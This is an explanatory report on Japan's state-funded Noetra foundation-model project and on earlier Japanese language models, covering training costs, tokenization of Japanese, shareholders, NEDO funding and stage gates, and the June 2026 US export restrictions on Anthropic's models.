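# Japan AI Foundation Model Development (now Noetra) and earlier Japanese language models

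## What is a foundation model, and what makes one Japanese?

Noetra is a Japanese company set up to build an AI model for industry and robots, with up to 1 trillion yen of state money. The telecommunications company SoftBank led its founding in April 2026, with the electronics group NEC, the carmaker Honda and Sony. It was called Japan AI Foundation Model Development until it was renamed by the end of June. By then, Japanese companies and research institutes had been building language models for several years, some from scratch and some on top of American and Chinese models. Their results are the best available guide to what Noetra can expect.

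A foundation model is a large AI model trained on broad data, which developers can adapt into many specialised systems. A language model is a foundation model that reads and writes text. It consists mostly of adjustable numbers called parameters, and a model's size is usually measured by how many it has. Before text reaches the model, a program called a tokenizer cuts it into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary.

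### How developers train a language model

Pre-training comes first and costs the most. The developer starts with random parameters, feeds the model trillions of tokens of text and has it predict each next token. After each batch, the training software adjusts the parameters slightly to make the correct tokens more likely. The model learns grammar, facts and a good deal of programming and arithmetic this way. At this stage it is good at continuing a text but unreliable at answering questions.

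Post-training turns a foundation model into something people can use. *PLaMo-100B* (Abe, Chubachi and colleagues, 2024) describes two common steps used on a model from the Tokyo company Preferred Networks. In supervised fine-tuning, the researchers trained the model on questions paired with the answers they wanted. In direct preference optimization, they trained it to favor the better of two answers to the same question. Language models generated much of this training material, because writing examples by hand is expensive and good Japanese ones are scarce.

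Some developers now add another stage in between. LLM-jp, a research community led by Japan's National Institute of Informatics, pre-trained its latest models on about 10.5 trillion tokens, then put them through "mid-training" on 1.2 trillion tokens (Liu, Kawahara and colleagues, 2026, *LLM-jp-4 Technical Report*). That stage added large amounts of question-and-answer data and raised the length of text the models can handle at once from about 4,000 tokens to about 64,000.

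Parameters are also called weights, and a model is open-weight if its developer publishes them. Anyone may download an open-weight model, run it on their own machines and train it further. Other developers keep their weights private and sell access over the internet. Open weights can still come with conditions. Liu and colleagues note that Meta's licences for Llama 3.1 and Llama 4 impose naming rules on released models trained with Llama's materials or outputs, and further conditions above a certain number of users. Publishing the weights also does not disclose what text the model was trained on.

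### What training costs

A rule of thumb gives the amount of computation:

operations ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

An operation here is a single addition or multiplication. *Hugging Carbon* (2026) traces the approximation to a 2020 OpenAI study by Kaplan and colleagues. *ScAn-Bench* (2026) explains the factor of 6. For each token, training takes about two operations per parameter to make the prediction and about four more to work out how to correct the parameters.

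PLaMo-100B has 100 billion parameters and was trained on 2 trillion tokens of text. For a model of that size, the rule gives 6 × (10^11) × (2 × 10^12), or 1.2 × 10^24 operations. GPUs are the processors used for nearly all such training. If 1,000 of them each sustained 4 × 10^14 operations a second, together they would do 4 × 10^17 a second and finish in 3 million seconds, about 35 days. Abe and colleagues got about 5.4 × 10^14 operations a second from each NVIDIA H100 GPU, 27% of the chip's theoretical speed. At that rate, 1,000 GPUs would need about 26 days.

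Because tokens count as much as parameters, size alone is a poor guide to how much computation went into training a model. The Chinese company Alibaba trained Qwen3-8B, which has 8 billion parameters, on 36 trillion tokens. *ÜberWeb* (2026) estimates that this took 1.7 × 10^24 operations. PLaMo-100B took fewer, though it is more than ten times as large.

A mixture-of-experts model divides much of its network into separate blocks called experts, and a small routing component picks a few of them for each token. This also changes the calculation, because the formula counts only the parameters active for a given token. The larger LLM-jp-4 model has 128 experts per layer and uses eight at a time, so 3.8 billion of its 32.1 billion parameters are active. Training it on roughly 12 trillion tokens took about 2.7 × 10^23 operations. The smaller LLM-jp-4 model, whose 8.6 billion parameters are all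 active, took about 6.2 × 10^23 for the same amount of text. The larger model therefore took less than half as much computation to train, but running it still requires memory for all 32.1 billion parameters.

The formula leaves out the experiments that come before a successful training run. To choose its mix of training text, LLM-jp tried 13 candidate mixes, each on a 7.7-billion-parameter model with a budget of 400 billion tokens. By the same formula, those trials total about 2.4 × 10^23 operations, nearly two fifths of the number needed to train the smaller model.

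### Four degrees of being Japanese

Officials and companies in Japan call different kinds of model "domestic". The government's Digital Agency invited developers of domestic language models to offer them for Gennai, the AI service for civil servants. *ガバメントAI（源内）で用いる国産の大規模言語モデル（LLM）の選定結果* (2026), the agency's summary of the selection, shows that it asked each applicant whether it had built its model from scratch or on top of another language model. Developers could apply with either kind. Public money has also gone to both kinds. The state funding agency NEDO backed the company ABEJA's continued pre-training, which means further pre-training of an existing model on new data. PLaMo-100B, developed under the government's GENIAC programme for model developers, was trained from scratch, starting with random parameters.

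It helps to ask what the owner of a "domestic" model actually controls. There are roughly four cases.

| How the model is Japanese | Training data | Weights | Place of operation | Future supply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-trained from scratch in Japan | Owner chooses all of it | Belong to the owner | Owner decides | Owner can train a successor if it has the chips and money |
| Foreign open-weight model with continued pre-training on Japanese text | Owner chooses only the added text | Owner holds a copy under the original licence | Owner decides | Present copy is safe; a newer base depends on the foreign developer |
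| Foreign model with only Japanese post-training | Owner chooses only the example answers | Owner holds a copy if the base is open | Owner decides if the base is open | Same dependence on the foreign developer |
| Japanese system that calls foreign models | Owner chooses none of it | Stay with the supplier | Supplier decides, sometimes offering a choice of region | Supplier can change, reprice or withdraw the model |

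Training from scratch gives the most control, but it does not remove foreign work from the model. LLM-jp was strict about the data for LLM-jp-4, using only what outsiders could obtain or reconstruct. It avoided the outputs of GPT, Claude and Llama, whose terms might have restricted what users could do with the result. But the designs follow Meta's Llama 2 and Alibaba's Qwen3. The developers also used another Qwen3 model to grade web pages for educational value, trained a filter on those grades, and rebuilt a collection of mathematical text with an open-weight model from OpenAI. The training ran on NVIDIA chips. Training from scratch still let LLM-jp know everything that went into the model and change any of it.

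Even a Japanese model trained from scratch can run on a foreign company's machines. Models for Gennai must run on the Government Cloud, the set of commercial cloud services that the state has approved. Sakura Internet was the only Japanese company among the chosen providers (Daiwa Institute of Research, 2025).

Continued pre-training is popular because it takes relatively little compute. Fujii, Nakamura and colleagues (2024), in *Continual Pre-Training for Cross-Lingual LLM Adaptation*, trained Llama 2 on about 100 billion more tokens, nine tenths of them Japanese, to make a family of models called Swallow. This additional training took about 4.2 × 10^22 operations for the 70-billion-parameter version, or 3.5% of the worked example above. That version's average score on Japanese tests rose from 48.3 to 55.3, while its English average fell by about 2 points. The two smaller versions scored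 8.4 to 17.4 points higher than the from-scratch Japanese models in the comparison. Those from-scratch models were early ones with 7 to 13 billion parameters, so the result shows how much a good foreign base model helped in 2023 but does not settle whether a larger Japanese effort could catch up.

A Japanese developer that builds on a foreign model has to keep that model's architecture and usually cannot find out what text its makers trained it on. If the foreign company stops publishing weights, the Japanese developer can keep running its copy but will have no newer version to build on.

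Post-training alone changes the model less deeply. It can teach a foreign model to write polite business Japanese or lay out an official letter, but it mostly won't supply facts about Japan that were missing from pre-training. If the base model is closed and the customer post-trains it through the supplier's own service, the supplier keeps even the adjusted weights.

At the far end, Japanese products send each request to a foreign model. Their owners control the interface, the instructions, the documents the system looks up and the choice of supplier. Daiwa Institute of Research warns that confidential data may leave the country, a foreign government may change its laws, and the service may stop in a crisis. The advantage is that owners can switch to a better model the week it comes out. *Buy versus Build an LLM* (Lu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) treats buying, building and combining the two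 as choices a government can make separately for each use.

### Why Japanese is a special case

Written Japanese combines thousands of Chinese characters with two sets of phonetic signs and puts no spaces between words. Tokenizers often handle it badly. A tokenizer's vocabulary consists of the most frequent pieces of text in a sample that is usually mostly English. The tokenizer splits any character missing from its vocabulary into the bytes that computers use to store it. Fujii and colleagues give the example of 猫 ("cat"), which Llama 2 split into three tokens that have no meaning on their own.

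With the Llama 3 tokenizer, a Japanese sentence needs on average 1.54 times as many tokens as its English counterpart, according to *MoTo* (2026). Users therefore pay more to process the same content in Japanese, because suppliers bill by the token. Suppliers also measure in tokens how much text a model can take in at once (Serval, 2026, *The Invisible Language Tax*). At that ratio, a limit of 128,000 tokens holds only as much Japanese content as about 83,000 tokens of English.

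The gap between Japanese and English token counts used to be larger. *Shared KV Heads, Sliding Windows, and Vocabulary Size* (Kannekanti, Chavan and Sandilya, 2026) compares several tokenizers on 1,997 news sentences. The first LLaMA model needed an average of 67.4 tokens for a Japanese sentence and 30.5 for the English one, a ratio of 2.2. Qwen2.5, whose vocabulary is almost five times as large, needed 38.4 and 26.6, a ratio of 1.4. *M-GATE* (Burkert, Peljak-Łapińska and Zelený, 2026) reports higher ratios for Japanese, from 2.4 to 4.4 across current tokenizers. Those ratios are based on characters per token, but one Japanese character carries far more information than one Latin letter, so comparing sentences with the same meaning is fairer.

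A developer who trains a model from scratch can design its tokenizer for Japanese. LLM-jp built its own from a sample that was about 18% Japanese. *Universal Byte-Level Encoding* (2026) estimates that share at 0.6% for the tokenizer of OpenAI's GPT-4o. A developer who starts from a foreign model can partly adapt its tokenizer afterwards. Fujii and colleagues added 11,176 Japanese entries to Llama 2's vocabulary, which cut the number of tokens in their Japanese text by 56.2%. Foreign tokenizers have improved, so saving tokens is a weaker reason to build a separate Japanese model than it was in 2023.

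The supply of text is a harder problem. Common Crawl, a non-profit archive of the web, is the main public source of training text. It is 5.72% Japanese and 41.06% English, according to figures used by Burkert and colleagues. Japanese still ranks third among their 30 languages, just behind German, but pre-training now uses trillions of tokens. LLM-jp gathered Japanese text as widely as its rules allowed and collected about 645 billion tokens, out of nearly 20 trillion in total. Without weighting, the mix would have been 91.1% English and 3.5% Japanese. The developers sampled Japanese sources at four to eight times the basic rate, which raised the Japanese share to roughly 16%.

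Developers have other ways to get more Japanese text. The *PLaMo 2 Technical Report* (2025) describes how Preferred Networks used its own language model to translate good English text into Japanese and paraphrase the Japanese Wikipedia. The National Institute of Information and Communications Technology (NICT), a state research institute, collects web pages itself. In fiscal 2025 it turned 70 billion Japanese pages into 44.3 terabytes of training text, according to its project summary, *世界最大級の高品質な日本語データを用いた日本文化、アイデンティティーに忠実なLLMの構築*. At three bytes per Japanese character, that is about 15 trillion characters, many times what LLM-jp could assemble under its stricter rules.

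## What company did SoftBank, NEC, Honda and Sony set up in April 2026?

Jiji Press' *SoftBank, Others Set Up New Firm to Develop High-Performance AI* first reported the company's founding on 12 April 2026. It cited unnamed "informed sources" who said that SoftBank, NEC, Sony and Honda had founded an AI developer and had each taken more than 10% of it. It also reported that several other firms were still negotiating over smaller stakes.

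SiliconANGLE's *Japanese tech giants launch joint venture targeting physical AI for robots* (2026) summarizes a fuller Nikkei Asia report from the same day. The new company planned to hire about 100 AI engineers, with a senior SoftBank executive as president. The investors included Nippon Steel, Kobe Steel and Japan's three largest banks. Some of those five may not have signed yet, since Jiji's sources spoke of negotiations, but all five were shareholders by July.

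Who controls the company is less clear than these reports suggest. "More than 10%" is only a lower limit, so SoftBank could still have a majority if NEC, Sony and Honda each hold just over that. The Decoder's *Steel giants, automakers, and banks plan to build Japan's answer* calls the company a new SoftBank unit that eight other corporations had invested in. Noetra gave no percentages when it presented its shareholders in July.

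SoftBank's parent, SoftBank Group, led a $40 billion funding round for OpenAI in 2025, so SoftBank companies are funding both an American supplier and a Japanese alternative to it.

Hironobu Tamba, who had spent years building language models at SoftBank, left to become the new company's president. He told Reuters that the project was a last chance for Japan to matter in the next wave of AI, according to The Next Web's *Noetra’s CEO calls his robot AI startup a ‘last chance’ for Japan* (2026).

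On 16 July, Noetra and the four companies issued a joint statement in which each chief executive explained what their company would contribute or hoped to gain. The founders' descriptions of their roles differed slightly from those in the April reports.

| Founder | Role reported in April | What its chief executive said in July |
|---|---|---|
| SoftBank | Develop the model together with NEC | Provide AI infrastructure and other resources |
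| NEC | Develop the model together with SoftBank | Contribute its experience of building models from scratch, then build specialised models on the result |
| Honda | Use the model first, in self-driving vehicles | Bring its manufacturing know-how and apply the results in mobility and robotics |
| Sony | Robots and gaming hardware | Apply what it learns to entertainment and semiconductors |

Honda's chief executive did not promise that Honda would be the first user. SoftBank's chief executive talked about infrastructure, not about developing the model, though SoftBank engineers are taking part. By then, the top technical job had gone to someone from outside the four companies.

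### How NEDO chose the company

The founders were aiming for a public contract from the start. On 24 March NEDO had invited bids for a five-year project to develop a multimodal foundation model for robots and other physical AI. Bids were due by noon on 22 April, ten days after the first news of the company. Large corporations rarely agree on a joint company in under three weeks, so the four had probably begun talking before NEDO invited bids.

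NEDO's 2026 rules for applicants, *「AI ロボット・フィジカル AI を見据えたマルチモーダル基盤モデル開発事業」の公募要領*, suited a venture of this kind. A newly founded company could bid without the usual three years of accounts. The outside reviewers had to check whether the engineers had built foundation models from scratch and run large clusters of GPUs, whether good developers could join "beyond their present employers", whether the organisation could reassign people as the work changed, and whether it was clear who made decisions. A company staffed by engineers on loan from several firms meets the requirement about outside developers almost by definition, but whether it is clear who makes decisions depends on how well the company is run.

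NEDO also refused partial bids. Each applicant had to cover general abilities such as reasoning, handling images, video and sound, and extending the model to physical tasks. Each had to do so on two tracks. On the development track, the contractor builds the model and makes it available. On the exploratory track, universities and research institutes in Japan and abroad work on newer methods that might improve it. NEDO reasoned that AI changes too fast for any one company, or for Japanese companies alone, to keep up.

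Noetra's partner AIST, a public research institute, leads the exploratory track and brings in the outside researchers. 台灣產經新聞網's *日本44家巨頭結盟共組「Noetra」，斥資兆圓打造國家級AI平台，確立技術主權！* (2026) reports that 13 research institutions, including the Institute of Science Tokyo, Cambridge and Oxford, are working on five subjects, including image generation and human-robot cooperation.

NEDO and METI, the industry ministry, announced the choice on 30 June. NEDO's one-page list, *「AI ロボット・フィジカル AI を見据えたマルチモーダル基盤モデル開発事業」実施予定先一覧*, names one project and two contractors, Noetra and AIST. It gives Japan AI Foundation Model Development as Noetra's former name, so the company had changed its name by then.

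*PFN to Participate in Noetra's Japan-Developed Multimodal Foundation Model Project* (2026), Preferred Networks' announcement of its own investment, is dated 16 June and already uses the new name, but the date is most likely a mistake for 16 July, the day Noetra launched. The text mentions that NEDO had selected Noetra and AIST, which NEDO did not make public until 30 June. The page is therefore poor evidence for a renaming in mid-June.

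### Forty-four shareholders, several of them rivals

Noetra presented itself in Tokyo on 16 July. The industry minister, Ryosei Akazawa, and NVIDIA's chief executive, Jensen Huang, attended. Huang described Japanese manufacturers' accumulated data and experience as a national treasure. He also had a commercial reason to attend, because Noetra plans to use about 27,500 of NVIDIA's newest processors.

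At the launch the company said it had 44 investors. The Next Web counts these as additional to the four founders, but that is a mistake. Noetra gave 44 as the total and named 42 of them, including the founders. Sorted by their main business, they look like this:

| Kind of company | Named investors |
|---|---|
| Founders | Honda, NEC, SoftBank, Sony Group |
| Other software, internet and AI companies | Fujitsu, KDDI Research, Matsuo Institute, Preferred Networks, Rakuten, Sakana AI |
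| Robots, machine tools and automation | DMG Mori, Fanuc, Kawasaki Heavy Industries, Okuma, Omron, Yamazaki Mazak, Yaskawa |
| Electronics, electrical equipment and instruments | Hitachi, Mitsubishi Electric, Murata, Oki Electric, Sharp, Shimadzu, Tokyo Electron, Toshiba |
| Steel | JFE Steel, Kobe Steel, Nippon Steel |
| Chemicals, medicines, air conditioning and printing | Asahi Kasei, Daiichi Sankyo, Daikin, Toppan |
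| Construction, energy and logistics | Daiwa House, JERA, Kajima, SG Holdings |
| Banks and insurers | Mitsui Sumitomo Insurance, Mizuho, MUFG, Nippon Life, Sumitomo Life, Sumitomo Mitsui Banking |

More than half of the named investors are manufacturers, though Honda is the only carmaker. Their data may matter more to a physical AI project than their money, because factories, steelworks and robot makers have records of machines at work that nobody can collect from the web. Jiji reported that Noetra and AIST intend to improve the model every fiscal year with data from manufacturers and other companies. However, owning shares does not oblige investors to provide such data, and Noetra did not say in July what they had agreed to share.

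The second row of the table is more surprising because it includes competitors. Preferred Networks, Sakana AI, Rakuten and Fujitsu all offer their own language models, as do two of the founders, SoftBank and NEC, and they compete for the same Japanese customers. Tamba said at the launch that the purpose was to bring together research and development that was spread across many organisations in Japan. The rivals kept their model businesses separate, but bought shares in a common company and, in some cases, lent it engineers.

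Preferred Networks is the most deeply involved. April reports described it as a partner that would supply some staff, but by July its co-founder and chief executive, Daisuke Okanohara, was leading model development at Noetra as joint research director for the NEDO project. He is also a technical director of AIST's exploratory track. Daisuke Tanaka, who heads development of the company's PLaMo models, is moving to Noetra on secondment with other PLaMo engineers.

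That choice makes sense partly because Preferred Networks has built models from scratch and has experience with robots and with control systems for oil refineries. Having one person work on both tracks may also help useful research reach the main model quickly. But Okanohara still heads a company with models to sell, and the best engineers cannot work full time on both PLaMo and Noetra's model. Seconded engineers can also return to their employers. The joint statement describes a research organisation "centered on" engineers on loan from the founders, other investors and AIST. It does not specify how many of the roughly 100 engineers in the April plan will be Noetra's own employees.

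The business monthly FACTA predicts regret in the headline of *「44社出資」の利害調整／後悔の予感しかない国策AI「ノエトラ」* (2026), from its September issue, and points to the need to reconcile 44 investors' interests. The danger is real, but a shareholder with a tiny stake may have very little say. How serious the problem is depends on how the votes are divided, which outsiders do not know.

### Where is NTT?

NTT, Japan's largest telecommunications group, is not on the list. It has its own language models and a long research tradition, and its competitors SoftBank, KDDI (through its research company) and Rakuten are all listed. NTT seems unlikely to be one of the two investors that Noetra did not name, because Noetra headed its list "major participating companies" and it would be odd to leave out a company of that size.

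NTT does not seem to have given a reason publicly, but it is pursuing physical AI by itself. In November it announced a system that lets a robot compare several possible movements before it acts. The system predicts whether each movement will make the load collapse or fall, and the robot then chooses one that should succeed. NTT's *ロボットが「動く前に未来を予測」、失敗を回避するフィジカルAI技術を開発* (2026) names airport baggage as one use. The group has also opened an AI development base in Silicon Valley, NTT DATA AIVista, with engineers from the big American technology companies, as 茶山 reported in *【潜入】NTTがAIブーム震源地に打ち立てた｢開発拠点｣の全貌…"GAFAM出身エリート"が結集したチームに秘めた野望* (2026). Noetra therefore cannot claim to unite the whole Japanese industry.

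### How much money, and from whom?

METI said on 30 June that it would provide 387.3 billion yen (about $2.4 billion) for the project in fiscal 2026, according to Jiji Press' *Japan to Provide Aid for Domestic AI Development Project*. Some outlets round the figure to 390 billion yen, including TechNews' *打造國產 AI 日本政府將金援軟銀「AI 專案」* (2026) and News On Japan's *METI to Provide 1 Trillion Yen to SoftBank Alliance and Others*.

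NEDO's call gives a slightly lower figure for the same year, a ceiling "in principle" of 383.4 billion yen per bid. The remaining 3.9 billion yen may cover NEDO's own costs and the market and technology surveys it plans to commission separately.

The better-known figure, 1 trillion yen over five years, is much less firm. NEDO did not promise that sum in its call. It asked each applicant to propose a provisional total up to fiscal 2030, split by year, and warned that changes in the government's budget or policy could alter the project. The 1 trillion yen is best read as the most the government expects to spend. If it spends that much, 613 billion yen remains for the last four years, or about 153 billion a year, some 60% less than in the first year.

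A likely reason for the heavy early spending is the cost of the computers. 台灣產經新聞網 reports that the state will pay for the NVIDIA processors, and NEDO called the initial investment in GPUs enormous.

The government is raising the money through its green transition bonds, which finance the shift to a low-carbon economy. The work must therefore help to reduce Japan's carbon dioxide emissions, and the contractors have to set a target for the reductions and measure them. NEDO argues that efficient AI will save energy in factories, and that Japan, which imports most of its energy, should not let foreign developers determine how much power its AI uses.

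The size of the private contribution is unknown. Noetra did not disclose in July what the 44 investors had paid, and Preferred Networks announced its investment without giving a sum. The April reports gave only percentages, which can't be converted into amounts without knowing the company's capital. All the published funding figures are for state money, so it would be wrong to describe the project as a trillion-yen investment by Japanese industry.

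### Why NEDO pays for everything and keeps the model

NEDO is commissioning the work, although news reports describe the funding as "aid" and "subsidies". Under a commission, NEDO pays for the research as a customer does, so the investors do not have to match its money. A subsidy would normally cover only part of a company's costs, and the company would pay the rest and own what it made.

NEDO explains the choice in its basic plan for the project, *「AI ロボット・フィジカル AI を見据えたマルチモーダル基盤モデル開発事業」基本計画*. A competitive model requires so many GPUs that a private Japanese company could hardly afford them alone. The agency also doubts that there is a reliable market, because demand for a general-purpose Japanese model could depend heavily on outside events, such as a foreign government extending its trade controls to users in other countries. NEDO also wants the model to serve as common infrastructure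 on which many companies build specialised systems.

The point about the market is an admission that Japanese companies may have little commercial reason to pay for a domestic model while American and Chinese ones stay available. If a foreign government cuts off their access, they will need one badly. On this view, the state is buying a kind of insurance for the whole country, which private investors rarely fund in full. The argument is sound up to a point, but a model too weak to replace the foreign ones would be of little use if they were cut off.

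Under Japan's version of the Bayh-Dole Act, an American law of 1980, a company can normally keep the patents and other intellectual property from research that the state commissions. NEDO has made an exception for the development track and will hold the intellectual property itself, because it doesn't want any single company to have a monopoly on the model. It will have the trained weights offered widely to Japanese developers and users. The normal rule applies to the exploratory track, so researchers there may keep the rights to what they invent.

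NEDO also owns any equipment that Noetra buys or makes under the contract if it costs at least 500,000 yen (roughly $3,000) and has a legal service life of a year or more. Public research institutes such as AIST keep ownership of theirs. NEDO would therefore own any NVIDIA processors that Noetra bought with contract money, but would gain no equipment if Noetra rented computing time instead. NEDO and Noetra are to decide during the project what happens to the equipment afterwards.

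Noetra's 44 investors own a company with a large research contract, but the main product of that contract will belong to the state, and competitors who never invested should be able to use it too. Shareholders can hope for early knowledge of the model, engineers who return with experience of a very large training run, and some influence over what Noetra works on first. NEC's chief executive was open about wanting to build specialised models on top of it. State ownership may be why so many rivals could agree to join, since none of them can keep the model for itself. It also gives each of them less reason to contribute its best people and data.

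### How the yearly stage gate works

Noetra's project runs until March 2031, but NEDO planned for the first contract to be signed in late August 2026 and to run only until March 2028. The project has to pass a stage gate in every fiscal year from 2026 on.

A committee of outside experts carries out the review. It tests the performance of the model that Japanese developers are to receive and compares the project with technical progress in Japan and abroad. NEDO can then change the goals, raise or cut the budget, or end the work. Both the call and the basic plan explicitly allow it to end the work. Besides the yearly reviews, NEDO requires regular progress reports and plans a broader evaluation in fiscal 2028 and another at the end.

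The standard the experts will use to pass or fail the project is not yet fixed. NEDO expects to use well-known benchmarks for knowledge and reasoning, but it found no established measure for models that combine text, images, video and physical information. A governing board under METI and a technical committee at NEDO will therefore revise the targets each year. This is sensible because a benchmark can become useless within months, but it also gives the ministry that sponsors the project a role in setting the standard, which it could lower as easily as raise. The written goals are loose enough to allow either. For instance, by March 2029 Noetra must have a model that can recognise and reason about text, images, video and sound and can produce synthetic training data for other models, but NEDO set no score for this goal.

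The first stage-gate review is due by the end of March 2027, and no result was public in early December 2026. Even if the contract was signed on time, the experts will have only about seven months of work to judge. The government has already assigned nearly two fifths of the planned money to that first year. A failure would embarrass everyone involved, so the review is more likely to adjust the project than to end it.

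Noetra's first contract with NEDO expires in March 2028, but Noetra does not expect its new computers to start operating until June of that year. NEDO will therefore have to decide whether to extend the contract before Noetra has trained anything on them.

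## Why does Japan want models of its own?

NEDO set out most of the official reasons in its basic plan for the project in March 2026, before Noetra existed. It argued that Japanese factories need a model they can trust with their data, that foreign trade controls could affect users in Japan, and that foreign developers should not decide how much energy Japanese AI consumes. In a later summary of the winning bid, NEDO added that building specialised models on foreign ones widens Japan's deficit in digital services and leaves future supply uncertain. The underlying problem is a shortage of workers, which the government hopes robots will relieve.

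Some of these reasons are good arguments for training a model from scratch, but a foreign open-weight model running on a computer in Japan would address others just as well.

### Nineteen days without Fable 5

In March, losing access to a foreign model was still a hypothetical danger. It became real on 12 June, when the US government ordered the American company Anthropic to bar all foreign nationals from its newest models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, three days after their release. The order, which Anthropic described in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), covered even the company's own foreign employees. Anthropic explained in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that it had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone. Its older models stayed available.

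The government believed that someone had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards against use in cyberattacks. Anthropic replied that the demonstration it had seen uncovered only a few minor, known software flaws, which other public models could also find.

The order matters to Japan mainly because it applied even to American allies. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains that Anthropic needed a licence to give any foreign person access, whatever their country or intended use. The US Commerce Department also treated remote use of a model as an export, although three opinions it published between 2009 and 2014 had suggested that remote use of cloud software was not one. The law firm calls the worldwide requirement unprecedented, and one of Anthropic's customers went to court over it.

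Japan's three largest banks had expected access to Mythos, which is unusually good at finding unknown flaws in software, as 東洋経済オンライン's *最新AI｢ミュトス｣のアクセス権､日本の3メガバンクが確保できる見通し* (2026) reported in May. After the order, large Japanese banks had to reconsider processes they were still introducing, according to the Daiwa Institute of Research. 최's *미토스 수출 통제에 韓도 직격탄…정부 "파악 중"* (2026) reported that South Korea's government and companies also lost access. Britain and the European Union lobbied for exemptions, according to Chandler's *Anthropic Fable 5 Withdrawal Exposes Sovereign AI Risks* (2026).

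American organisations were the first to regain access to Mythos 5, when the US government cleared more than 100 of them on 26 June. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day. Meanwhile, OpenAI had limited its new GPT-5.6 models to vetted partners, also at the government's request. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) covers both companies.

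How much a domestic model would help depends on how broad a future cut-off is. In June the Daiwa analysts thought the order would most likely remain a one-off measure against Anthropic. They also described a worse case, in which Washington restricts every advanced American model. A second American supplier would be enough protection in the first case but not in the second.

Sakana AI used this danger to sell Fugu, a system that passes work to a changeable pool of other models. It launched Fugu while Fable 5 was unavailable and promised top performance "without the risk of export controls". In *Sakana Fugu*, the company argues that Fugu can switch to other models if one supplier restricts access. That is an advantage when a single company cuts off access, but Fugu mostly coordinates models that other companies own. Sakana AI had to leave Fable 5 and Mythos out of the pool because it couldn't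 get them either. If several American suppliers did so at once, Fugu would have much less to coordinate. Sakana AI plans to add open models and more of its own, which would make the promise more convincing.

An open-weight model offers firmer protection, because nobody can recall a copy that is already on a Japanese machine. The day after the American order, the Chinese company Z.ai released GLM-5.2 with open weights and a licence that allows almost any use. *Fable 5 の提供再開が示す AI 規制の限界*, by the Daiwa analysts 田邉 and 新田 (2026), reports that some experts rated it equal to Mythos in cybersecurity. The nearest substitute for the missing American model was therefore Chinese, but Japan wants to depend less on both the United States and China. Z.ai could also withhold its next model.

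Japan can build its own successor models only if it trains from scratch. But a bank trying to find flaws in its software before attackers do gains little from a domestic model that misses them. Noetra's project would not have directly met this need, because its main purpose is physical AI. In June, the Daiwa Institute of Research described the government's emphasis on factories and robots as a way to concentrate resources after Japan fell behind in general models, and suggested that the country look again at securing the most advanced models.

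By August, Japanese banks were working with the American companies Google and Anthropic on cyberdefence, according to *Banks in Japan Turn to AI for Cyberdefense* (Amari, 2026). The three largest banks had also bought shares in Noetra by then. They seem to want the best foreign model now and a Japanese alternative in case they need one later.

### Who should learn from Japanese factories?

METI's plan for evaluating the project, *効果検証シナリオ* (2026), calls for a model that companies can safely train on data from Japanese workplaces. SoftBank's chief executive, Junichi Miyakawa, argued in Noetra's joint statement with its founders that Japan must be able to use this data securely inside the country.

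Keeping data in Japan does not by itself require a Japanese model. A steelmaker can download a foreign open-weight model, run it in its own building and train it on its own records without sending anything abroad. Its data risks leaving Japan only if it uses a closed model over the internet.

METI's diagram of the planned system has a general foundation model at the bottom, models for particular industries trained on their data above it, and models for individual companies trained on their own knowledge at the top. The most secret data therefore enters at the top layer, for which a foreign open-weight model would be an adequate base.

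The case for a Japanese model is stronger when it comes to designing and pre-training the foundation model itself. METI wants the model to handle measurements such as wear and heat as well as text and images, and designing a model for such inputs from the start is easier than adding them to someone else's language model. Companies could also pool data for pre-training without handing it to a foreign developer. But models sometimes reproduce parts of their training data, and NEDO intends to offer the weights widely in Japan, so manufacturers will want to know what data a competitor could extract from them.

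Noetra's model is meant to produce synthetic data for training other models, which is an argument for independence. Some foreign companies now use technical measures to block such use of their models, going beyond licence terms like those LLM-jp was careful to avoid. According to the Daiwa Institute of Research, requests to Fable 5 that look like attempts to copy its abilities into another model go to a weaker Claude model instead. A Japanese developer therefore needs a source of synthetic data whose owner permits this use. A foreign open-weight model with a permissive licence would qualify, so training from scratch isn't strictly necessary here either. The quality of the data will also be limited by the quality of the model that produces it.

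Language and culture play a smaller part in the case for Noetra than in the case for earlier Japanese projects. NEDO gives neither as a reason in its basic plan, though Noetra promises "advanced Japanese language understanding" in its first models. Continued pre-training can make a foreign model much more fluent in ordinary Japanese, as the Swallow models showed. Training from scratch also lets developers choose every source, which matters more if the concern is whose account of Japanese history or manners a model has learned.

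### Would a domestic model shrink the digital deficit?

Japan pays foreign companies more for digital services than it earns from selling such services abroad. Economists call the difference the digital deficit. It was 6.7 trillion yen in 2025, slightly less than in 2024, according to 久後's *国際収支統計が映す近年の日本経済の特徴* (2026).

The name is misleading, because the largest item is professional and management consulting, with a deficit of 2.5 trillion yen. Telecommunications, computer and information services, which include software and cloud computing, account for 2.4 trillion. Most of the rest is copyright fees and similar payments. The breakdown has no separate item for AI.

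Japan's surplus from tourism was also 6.7 trillion yen in 2025. In effect, the country spends what it earns from foreign visitors on foreign software, advice and content. In *サービス収支赤字10兆円時代の足音*, the Mizuho Bank economist 唐鎌 (2025) considers this a poor exchange for a country with a shrinking population, because hotels and restaurants need many workers and cannot grow indefinitely, while payments for digital services can. He also suspects that the outflow helps keep the yen weak.

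A domestic model could reduce only part of this deficit. Even if Japan's whole net deficit in telecommunications, computer and information services vanished, 4.3 trillion yen would remain. A company that downloads a foreign open-weight model often pays no licence fee, so it can already avoid paying foreign companies for AI if it runs the model on Japanese-owned machines.

The machines also come from abroad. 久後 found that goods related to AI investment led a rise in Japan's real imports in 2025, and Noetra's order for NVIDIA processors will add to these imports. For some years the project may simply shift spending from the services deficit to the goods deficit. It would pay off later if Japanese companies sold robots or AI services abroad. Encouragingly, Japan's earnings from telecommunications, computer and information services rose to 2.2 trillion yen in 2025, one reason the overall digital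 deficit stopped growing.

### Energy and the carbon target

NEDO's energy argument is that the developer of a foundation model decides how large it is and how much of it runs for each token, which affects the power consumption of everything built on it. A developer in a country with cheap electricity has less reason to save power, and Japan would be accepting that developer's design choices if it used the model.

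A developer that trains a model from scratch controls all this, but users of open-weight models can also choose from many sizes and designs, including economical mixture-of-experts models, and can compress a model to make it cheaper to run. Foreign developers also have a reason to save power, because they pay for it whenever they serve customers. The argument would be much stronger if efficient foreign models were hard to find.

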